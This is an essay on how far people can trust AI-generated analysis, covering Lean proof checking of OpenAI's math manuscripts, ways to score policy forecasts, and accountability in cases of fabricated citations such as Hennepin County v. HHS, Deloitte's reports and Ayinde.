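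Burge's entitlement disappears when there is reason for doubt, so his principle supports trusting AI systems less than it seems to. A program that carries out a fixed calculation gives little reason for doubt, but a chatbot that sometimes invents studies gives a good deal, so an analyst can't use Burge's argument to justify copying the chatbot's answer about rents. It is more useful for him to ask, as Tymoczko did about Simon, what evidence there is that the source is reliable on this kind of question.

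For the four-colour theorem, that evidence has grown. In the early 1980s a student checking part of the proof found a significant mistake in the work Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they repaired it. Another team published a simpler proof in 1997, also with a computer's help. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a program called a *proof checker* verified every step, including those that Appel and Haken had worked out themselves.

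#### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean, the proof checker used in the recent AI work, is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from definitions and accepted axioms. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. Specialists can read the kernel's code and recheck a proof with an independently written kernel.

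The guarantee covers only the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, so people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 when both are natural numbers, so a theorem that looks ordinary may mean something its author did not intend. A theorem can also be automatically true because it assumes something impossible. For example, any statement about every even prime number greater than 2 is true, because there aren't any.

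The four-colour theorem is false if someone defines its terms carelessly. If countries count as neighbours when they touch at a single point, a round map with five slices meeting in the middle needs five colours. A reader can catch this by reading the definitions, without following the proof. She should also check which axioms the proof uses, since someone could have added the desired conclusion as an assumption.

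### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model it has not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. They include claimed solutions to very well-known problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science.

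Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but most of the main results did not at first. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share with a formal version at about 42 percent. The number in its title is lower because it excludes three manuscripts withdrawn on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It had warned that results without a formal version might contain mistakes.

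If the kernel has accepted a proof of a claim in the release, readers can believe the formal statement even if no human has read the proof, but they still need to read the statement. If a claim has no Lean version, it remains an unchecked claim from a model with a short public record until a specialist evaluates the argument. An earlier episode suggests caution: OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company believed that at least five were probably right, but experts had already rejected one in which it had been confident, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

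The number of failed attempts matters much more for proofs without a Lean version. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that each of the ten results OpenAI published in August had a Lean proof. Commenting on the cost per solution, the programmer Simon Willison remarked in *1st August 2026* (2026) that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems the model had tried without success. OpenAI did give a figure in October. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of 4,000 attempted proofs are correct and that a human reviewer accepts 95 percent of correct proofs and 5 percent of faulty ones. She would accept 380 correct proofs and 180 faulty ones, so nearly a third of those she accepted would be wrong. A sound kernel would accept none of the faulty ones, however many there were.

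Proof checkers also don't test whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that an earlier result from OpenAI's Astra model was less original than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Nor do proof checkers test how the model reached its results. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results.

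News reports disagreed about whether mathematicians had endorsed the results. OpenAI had consulted a new advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* wrote that the group had not endorsed the results, although it had said that they included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the group's task as advising on how to present and release such work, so its members probably had not checked hundreds of proofs. A reader who saw only Engadget's report could easily have counted them as independent evaluators.

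### What could do this job for a policy claim

Nobody can use a proof checker like Lean to prove that a bill will lower rents, because that depends on what owners, builders and tenants do. People who want to rely on an AI system's policy analysis without evaluating each claim have to test the system in other, less decisive ways.

#### Scored forecasts

The most direct method is to record a system's forecasts and score them once the results are known. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so a system with a higher average has done worse than that baseline.

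The system's record has to be long. If a system was right in 8 of 10 forecasts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 44 and 97 percent. With 80 right out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. The record also has to include claims that turned out false, since a system that supports every claim gives no evidence for any of them.

For policy claims, the results often come too late. If the effect on rents takes five years to appear, the company will probably have replaced the AI system several times before anyone can score its forecast. Even then, the bill's effect may be unclear. If rents rise by 3 percent after the bill passes, it may still have worked, because they might have risen by 7 percent without it. Nobody can observe the town without the bill, so economists estimate the difference by comparing the town with similar ones, and they may disagree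 about which towns are similar.

It helps to score earlier steps in the argument. The AI system could forecast how many building permits the town will issue in the first year, which anyone can check by counting them. A bad forecast would cast doubt on every part of the argument that depends on new apartments, though getting the permits right wouldn't prove that rents will fall.

#### Tests on past cases

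Testing the system on past cases provides results at once. A group of tenants' associations could list 100 cities that voted on such laws and ask the system to forecast what happened in each, as long as its training data did not already contain the answers. The associations could share the cost and all cite the same record.

Duede's warning applies here because conditions change. If most of those cities passed their laws when interest rates were low, builders could borrow cheaply and put up new apartments quickly. When borrowing is expensive, the same law may produce hardly any. The associations should therefore report results separately for cases that resemble the current one. If only four of the 100 were small towns with high interest rates, the relevant record is four forecasts.

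#### Audits

An outside auditor can test an AI system on cases that its developer hasn't seen and look for patterns that a single user would miss. Ross gives the example of a system that never receives information about race but combines postcodes and universities in a way that amounts to a judgement based on race. An auditor can find this by comparing the system's decisions about similar people, without looking inside the system.

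The auditor's report is itself an endorsement, so the earlier questions about what a reviewer compared, and with what, also apply to it. The report covers only one version of the system and certain tasks, so an audit of how well the system summarises research would provide very little evidence about the quality of its forecasts.

#### A second AI system

Asking a second AI system is much cheaper. In the earlier example, the AI answered yes to 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and its yes raised the voter's confidence from 50 to 82 percent. If a second system with the same rates also says yes, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, her confidence should rise to 95 percent.

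However, the two systems may share sources and therefore make the same mistakes. Suppose the second system copies the first one's answer half the time and judges independently the other half. It will then agree with 95 percent of the first system's correct yes answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, so her confidence should rise only to about 88 percent.

Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it checks the proof against fixed rules and wasn't trained on the documents that led to the model's error. Ordinary software can check parts of a policy analysis in a similar way. A short program can recalculate every percentage in the AI's briefing or confirm that each cited study appears in a library catalogue. These checks don't depend on another AI system's judgement, but they can't establish that rents will fall.

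#### Disagreements about values

Some questions would remain even if the AI system had a perfect record. Ross mentions COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people had received high-risk ratings almost twice as often as white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses. The courts could not have used more accurate measurement to decide which kind of fairness to choose.

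The housing bill raises the same difficulty. It might lower the average rent by 4 percent but raise rents in the oldest buildings, where the poorest tenants live. Even if a forecast were right about both effects, the association would still have to decide whose interests should come first and defend that choice to its members.

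## Establishing who answers when the endorsed analysis is wrong

Suppose the tenants' association had published the AI system's rent claim unchecked, and a reporter then found that the main study behind it doesn't exist. Many members would want to hold somebody accountable. That could mean four different things, and the person who can do one of them may be unable to do another.

### Four things accountability can mean

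| Meaning | What it requires | Who could do it at the association |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Stating what the claim rested on and why that seemed good enough | The analyst, who knows what he asked the AI system and what he did with the answer |
| Correcting | Withdrawing the claim and telling the people who heard it | The press office, which has the mailing list |
| Paying for harm | Compensating people who lost something because of the error | The association, since the analyst probably couldn't afford to |
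| Being sanctioned | Losing a job, contract, licence or position | The analyst, his manager, or the board if members vote it out |

*Answerability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain and justify a claim they vouched for. It is the most useful of the four to a voter deciding whether to believe the association next time. A resignation shows her that somebody took the error seriously, but she won't know whether anyone will check the next press release.

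Sanctions can also make explanations harder to get. An analyst who expects to lose his job for using AI has a reason to say he found the study somewhere else, and once he has left, his employer can no longer order him to explain. Birmingham's chief constable, for example, retired long before the police watchdog reached any findings. American aviation has a partial remedy. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA normally escape a fine or suspension, so investigators learn about mistakes that pilots would otherwise hide.

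### Why responsibility is hard to assign

The analyst copied the rent claim, his manager approved it because the analyst is usually careful, and the board approved it because the manager had. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

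Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. By this method, the analyst is responsible for copying a claim he hadn't tested, and the manager for approving it without asking what the analyst had compared it with. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because they may not have known about the error and may have been unable to stop it. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats the person who made the error like the person who sat quietly in the meeting.

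However, the individual faults may seem too small for the harm. If five people each made a forgivable slip, mildly reproaching each of them is hardly a proportionate response to parliament passing a law based on invented evidence. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson proposed holding particular people responsible for how an organisation is set up. At the association, that would include whoever decided that statements should go out in two days with no time for checks.

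The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may do things that neither could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what the machines do.

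This gap is fairly narrow for endorsements. A chatbot's false claim about rents reaches the voter only because a person chose to vouch for it, and that person could have known that chatbots sometimes invent things. Some philosophers doubt that the gap exists at all. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have more flexible ways of holding each other responsible than Matthias assumed. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into several gaps and treated blame separately from the ability to account for what happened. Their distinction matters here because a rule about who takes the blame can still leave the public without an explanation.

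In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human who works with an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even if they had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The experiments by Kim and colleagues give some support to her concern, since after an error participants lost trust in the human expert but not in the AI.

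The association's analyst had a kind of control that the Air France pilots lacked, because he could have declined to endorse the claim. The pilots had a few minutes to work out what was happening, and they had to act. But if the analyst's manager gave him an hour to check 44 sources and told him that the press release would go out regardless, his name on the document would mainly protect the manager, and Elish's description would fit him well.

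### The missing studies in *Hennepin County v. HHS*

An American court recently heard a case involving official documents that cited studies nobody could find. Since 2010 Congress has funded local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. It requires them to be medically accurate and reserves three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes that rigorous studies have shown to work. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for new grants. Applicants now had to teach abstinence and promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later, HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued.

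The two notices cited seven articles between them. On 4 July a legal assistant for the plaintiffs searched for all seven on Google. She then looked for the ones she couldn't find in the journals' contents pages, the authors' CVs and research databases. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, described the search in a sworn statement filed with Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

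| Article as HHS cited it | What the plaintiffs found |
|---|---|
| Hall and others on factors in unintended pregnancy (2012) | Not in the cited issue or on Hall's CV. HHS gave the pages as 1–8, but the issue's printed articles start at page 388. Apparently invented |
| Klaus on abstinence and teenage fertility awareness (2004) | Not in the online library of the institute that supposedly published it. Apparently invented |
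| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception" (2012) | Not in the cited issue. The same authors published an article with a similar title in another journal, about young adults who think they are infertile |
| Manhart and others on adolescents with overlapping sexual partners (2011) | Not in the cited issue. Manhart published an article with a similar title in another journal, but it studied people aged 18 to 39 |
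| Sinai and others on fertility awareness methods (2012) | Not in the cited issue. A similar article elsewhere reviews family planning methods and doesn't support HHS's claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to abstain |
| O'Donnell on the definition of health promotion (2009) | Found |
| Hebert-Beirne and others on teaching pelvic health in schools (2017) | Found |

The notice for programmes with proven results cited six of these articles, and five of the citations were faulty. A tired employee could easily name the wrong journal, but the mistake in the Manhart title is more serious because it turned a study of adults into evidence about teenagers, which is what HHS needed.

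Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). For the facts about the citations, he relied on Talmor, who had relied on the legal assistant and on her own reading of the studies. This chain of deference ended with someone who had evaluated the claim. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services could also have embarrassed the plaintiffs by producing any one of the missing articles, but the part of its *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that defends the notices on their merits does not mention the citations.

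#### What the judge decided

Cooper found it remarkable that the notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support HHS's claims, and he called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The plaintiffs had asked him to infer that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices, but he did not find that it had. He didn't need to establish the cause, because American law requires an agency to give a reasonable explanation that fits its evidence, and an invented study can't support one, whether a chatbot or an employee invented it.

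The passage on citations is a small part of a 61-page opinion. Cooper had several other reasons for thinking that the new policy was probably unlawful:

- HHS had not defined terms such as "gender ideology" and the "normalization" of teenage sex, so applicants couldn't know how to comply;
- the evidence before him suggested that abstinence-only teaching is generally ineffective at delaying sex and reducing pregnancy;
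- HHS itself acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy;
- HHS had abandoned earlier policies without explaining why.

He would probably have reached the same result if all seven citations had been accurate.

Some headlines claimed more than this. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* turned a comment about a typical sign of AI into an order that Cooper never gave. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* could suggest that the cancelled grants had survived, but they remained cancelled.

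Cooper also gave no weight to qualifications that the government's lawyer offered at the hearing. The lawyer said that not all of a programme's teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought such qualifications might be sensible, but they hadn't come from HHS, and courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it made the decision. The voter could apply the same rule to the tenants' association. If the association's lawyer finds a genuine study after the scandal breaks, she has a new reason to believe the rent claim, but the association still had no good reason to endorse it when it did.

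#### What happened after the ruling

A *preliminary injunction* is a temporary order that protects a party from harm that a court could not undo later, if that party is likely to win. In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the new policy until he makes a final ruling, and told both sides to propose a timetable by 1 September. He had warned that his conclusions were tentative because he had worked quickly and without HHS's full records. He did not restore the cancelled grants because another court, which hears contract claims against the government, may have exclusive power over them.

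On 25 September, NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that Cooper was expected to decide soon whether to reinstate the grants. With less than a week left in the budget year, HHS had given out about $500,000 of the $101 million that Congress had provided. The head of a Montana organisation that had taught teenagers in 21 counties told NPR that it would have to lay off staff. The organisation's loss came from the cancellations, which HHS justified by its new priorities, so it shouldn't be blamed on the faulty citations.

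HHS did not immediately comment on the ruling, according to Langreo (2026) in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*. It also did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment, HealthDay reports. The injunction bars HHS from using the notices' new criteria but doesn't require anyone to reveal who wrote the citations or how.

### What followed in five other cases

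Courts rarely get involved in such errors. More often, journalists or academics find them and the organisation decides for itself how to respond.

| Document | Who exposed the errors | Who responded, and how | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report on Australia's welfare system (2025) | A researcher, whose concerns the *Australian Financial Review* reported | Deloitte admitted using AI and issued a corrected report | Partial refund of a fee of about A$440,000 |
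| Deloitte's healthcare report for Newfoundland and Labrador (2025) | The *Independent*, a local news outlet | Deloitte corrected the citations and stood by its recommendations | No refund announced by late November 2025 |
| South Africa's draft AI policy (2026) | News24 and the civil rights group Article One | The minister withdrew the draft and promised consequences for staff | The policy itself, at least for a time |
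| The *Make America Healthy Again* report (2025) | The news outlet NOTUS, then *The Washington Post* | The White House blamed formatting and issued a new version | None known |
| The *Chicago Sun-Times* summer reading list (2025) | Readers and the news site 404 Media | The writer, the company that supplied the list and the newspaper all made statements | The writer lost the company's work, and the newspaper did not charge subscribers for the supplement |

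#### Deloitte's two reports and the refund

The consulting firm Deloitte corrected both reports but insisted that their conclusions still held. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the Australian report cited nonexistent research and contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The Canadian report, for which the province had paid nearly C$1.6 million, attributed invented papers to real researchers, some of whom had never worked together.

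A Deloitte spokesperson said that AI had supported only "a small number of research citations" in the Canadian report and that the corrections did not affect its findings. But according to the investigation that Paoli summarises, the report had used made-up papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If a conclusion still holds without its source, the author should be able to name the other evidence for it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the recommendation was sound all along or whether Deloitte decided on it first and looked for sources afterwards.

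News reports disagree about the Australian refund. iAfrica says Deloitte repaid $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged. Paoli gives $290,000 as the price of the whole report and calls the refund partial. At the exchange rate then, 440,000 Australian dollars were worth about 290,000 American dollars, so both figures are almost certainly the full price in different currencies. Australia's employment department had said that Deloitte would repay the last instalment of the contract. The refund was therefore smaller than the full price, and reports should not give $290,000 as its size. The error probably arose when someone repeated the number without its currency.

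A refund also goes to the client, who may not be the person harmed by the error. The Australian government got back part of what it paid for a report on how it penalises people on welfare. If anyone had lost benefits because of a false citation, the refund would not have compensated them.

#### Corrections without explanations

In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health for its *Make America Healthy Again* campaign. NOTUS found that at least seven of the sources did not exist, according to BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.'s MAHA Report*. *The Washington Post* found dead links in at least 21 of the report's 522 footnotes. It also found that some links contained a marker typical of ChatGPT, iAfrica reports. Futurism noted there was no definitive proof that Kennedy's department had used AI. The marker suggests only that someone used ChatGPT to find sources.

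The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors in the children's health report "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours. Bad formatting might explain a dead link, but not a citation to a study that doesn't exist. The revision left open how such citations had got into the report and whether the same people would check the next one. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had led the work on the report while heading HHS. A year later, HHS cited studies that the plaintiffs in the grants case couldn't find.

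South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, gave a fuller answer when he withdrew his department's draft policy on AI. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and he promised consequences for the people responsible for "drafting and quality assurance". Including both groups makes sense, because an invented source gets into a policy only if one person adds it and another fails to check it. According to iAfrica, no government had previously withdrawn an official document over AI-generated falsehoods. A draft is easier to withdraw than a policy in force, though, because nobody depends on it yet.

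#### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a supplement that recommended 15 books for the summer. Ten of them did not exist, though the list attributed them to real authors such as Isabel Allende. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had made the list with AI and admitted that he hadn't checked it. He had written it for King Features, which sells articles to newspapers, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had published it too.

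This is Thompson's problem on a small scale. Buscaglia could have looked up the titles in a few minutes, so he was not in a moral crumple zone and it was fair to blame him. But nobody at King Features or the two newspapers seems to have looked them up either. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. That was probably true, but it didn't help readers, who saw the newspaper's name on the cover, trusted the newspaper, and had no reason to know who Buscaglia was. King Features stopped working with him, which was a much greater loss to him than losing a free supplement was to the newspaper.

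### Three legal approaches

Judges have dealt with relayed analysis in at least three ways: requiring its producer to explain it, requiring the person presenting it to check it, and refusing to hear it.

#### The producer must explain: SCHUFA

A lender in Germany refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

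The European Union's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The court held that producing a score is such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. German judges had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not be responsible for the decision and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

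In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A credit agency can probably meet this standard, but the maker of a chatbot would find it much harder to explain one answer about rents in this way.

The SCHUFA ruling covers decisions about individuals, so the voter can't use it to demand an explanation of the housing analysis. Its reasoning still helps show who really made a decision. If an agency's officials accept nearly every recommendation from an AI system, the system effectively makes the decisions, even though the officials sign them and are formally in charge.

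#### The presenter must check: Ayinde

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent judgments in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the second, a solicitor had filed documents that cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had trusted research that the client did with AI.

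The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before they use it. This duty also applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as a lawyer is responsible for using a trainee's work. The solicitor therefore couldn't defend himself by saying he had only passed the citations on. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. In the first case, another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

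The barrister denied having used AI to write her argument. The court thought that either she had used it or she had deliberately included fake citations. It considered either serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, but decided not to start them. As in the HHS case, the judges didn't have to prove that a chatbot was involved.

This approach would suit the rent claim because it would make the association responsible for checking whatever it published. It works well for lawyers because judgments are easy to look up, opposing lawyers have a reason to check them, and a regulator can end a lawyer's career. But the association has no comparable regulator, and usually no opponent who reads its footnotes.

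#### The court refuses to hear it: expert witnesses

American federal courts let expert witnesses rely on other people's data if experts in their field reasonably do so, but they generally don't let an expert simply repeat someone else's conclusion. In *Dura Automotive Systems v. CTS* (2002), an expert on groundwater relied on computer models that colleagues had built to show where pollution had spread. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a scientist may not serve as the "mouthpiece" of a scientist in another specialty. The expert couldn't defend the choices his colleagues had made in the models, so the other side couldn't test those choices by questioning him.

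The association's analyst would be in a worse position than the groundwater expert, because the expert's colleagues could have testified themselves and an AI system can't testify under oath.

*Kohls v. Ellison* concerned a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to influence elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted a statement by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The statement cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had asked GPT-4o to help draft it and had left notes to himself to add citations, which the system apparently treated as a request to supply them.

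In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the citation errors were an honest mistake, but she excluded the whole statement, which Hancock had declared under penalty of perjury to be true, and refused to let Ellison submit a corrected one. Her ruling was much harsher than Deloitte's treatment by its clients, and it may have deprived the court of accurate expert evidence. But an expert who can always correct his citations after the other side finds the errors has less reason to check them first. Provinzino also suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

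A committee of American judges and lawyers has proposed a rule of evidence, Rule 707, for machine output that a party presents without an expert. The output would have to meet the same standard as expert testimony, which includes sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee published the proposal in August 2025, and the public could comment until 16 February 2026. The rule is not law, and even if every required body approves it, it could not take effect before December 2027 under the usual timetable. It would not apply directly to an expert who presents an AI system's conclusions, because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover that.

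### What binds advocacy groups and party experts

A voter who believed the tenants' association's rent claim could hardly sue. The association has no duty to a court, and its press release doesn't decide anyone's loan. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), Britain's highest court accepted that someone who gives careless advice may have to compensate a person who relied on it, but the bank being sued wasn't liable because it had given its reference "without responsibility". In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the same court held that a company's auditors owed no such duty to everyone who might buy shares after reading the accounts. An association that speaks to a whole electorate is even less likely to owe one, and the voter would struggle to show what the bill had cost her.

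Laws against false statements rarely help either. Defamation law protects people whose reputations a statement damages, not people it misleads about rents. In the United States, the Constitution protects much false speech, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals. Caution is justified in politics because a government that could punish mistaken claims about its policies would be tempted to punish its opponents first.

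Some groups risk slightly more if the analysis they endorse is wrong. The charity regulator for England and Wales tells charities that their campaign material must be factually accurate and have a legitimate evidence base. Witnesses who knowingly mislead a committee of the British parliament can be in contempt, but that doesn't cover an adviser who sincerely believes a wrong AI answer.

In practice, members, donors and voters impose the main penalties, but none of these groups does so reliably. Donors who want the housing bill to pass may not mind that the association exaggerated its benefits. Members may care more but never hear of the error. Voters can punish a party, but they must judge its AI-assisted rent forecast along with its policies on tax, schools and other issues. The party's housing expert may not face voters, because the politicians who repeated her claim stand for election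 instead.

These penalties also depend on someone finding the error. In the five cases above, journalists, academics or readers had to check the footnotes. A small group's press release may never attract that much attention, and a reader can't expose a wrong forecast by searching for a cited title and finding that it doesn't exist.

Because outsiders can do so little, the organisation's promises beforehand matter. Besides giving a contact for questions, as in its model disclosure, the association could promise to send corrections to everyone who received the original claim and keep all its corrections on one page. A newspaper could then ask for that page before quoting the association again. A group that has promptly corrected several mistakes may deserve more trust than one that has corrected none, because the latter may never have looked for its mistakes.

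### Whether someone can be punished but unable to explain

Critics of opaque AI sometimes argue that we can punish a human who vouches for its output, but that this person can't explain the output. Koskinen's objection to treating the human and the AI as one agent suggests a similar view. The argument is correct about the 4 percent forecast, since the association could dismiss the analyst when the forecast failed, but he could never explain the figure.

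Most of the cases in this section, by contrast, can be explained without understanding how a language model works. Buscaglia recommended books that don't exist because he didn't look them up. The lawyers in *Ayinde* and the people who wrote the Deloitte reports could have checked their citations against a library catalogue or a database of judgments. For errors like these, "the AI got it wrong" is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out why nobody noticed.

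Even for the 4 percent forecast, the analyst can explain why he relied on it. If somebody had tested the system on similar bills, he could point to its record. Nobody had, so he would have to admit that he had no good reason to endorse the figure. Unless his manager gave him no choice, he could have left the figure out, so it is fair to sanction him.

It doesn't follow that punishment can replace explanation. The threat of dismissal will make an analyst check more citations, which will catch errors. But when nobody can check the forecasts, he can only respond by endorsing fewer of them. That is an improvement if they are unreliable, but a loss if the system is better than his own judgement. If he is dismissed, the association's next analyst will know no more than he did about which forecasts to trust.

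Someone else in the chain may have to answer for the forecast. In the SCHUFA case, the court made the company that had calculated the score responsible for explaining it, because the bank could not have done so. The association can do something similar by contract. Before it pays for a forecasting tool, it can require the vendor to disclose how the tool has performed on past housing bills and to tell customers when it discovers a serious error. If the vendor refuses, the association knows in advance that it alone would have to answer questions about the forecast, and it can decide whether it still wants to endorse it.
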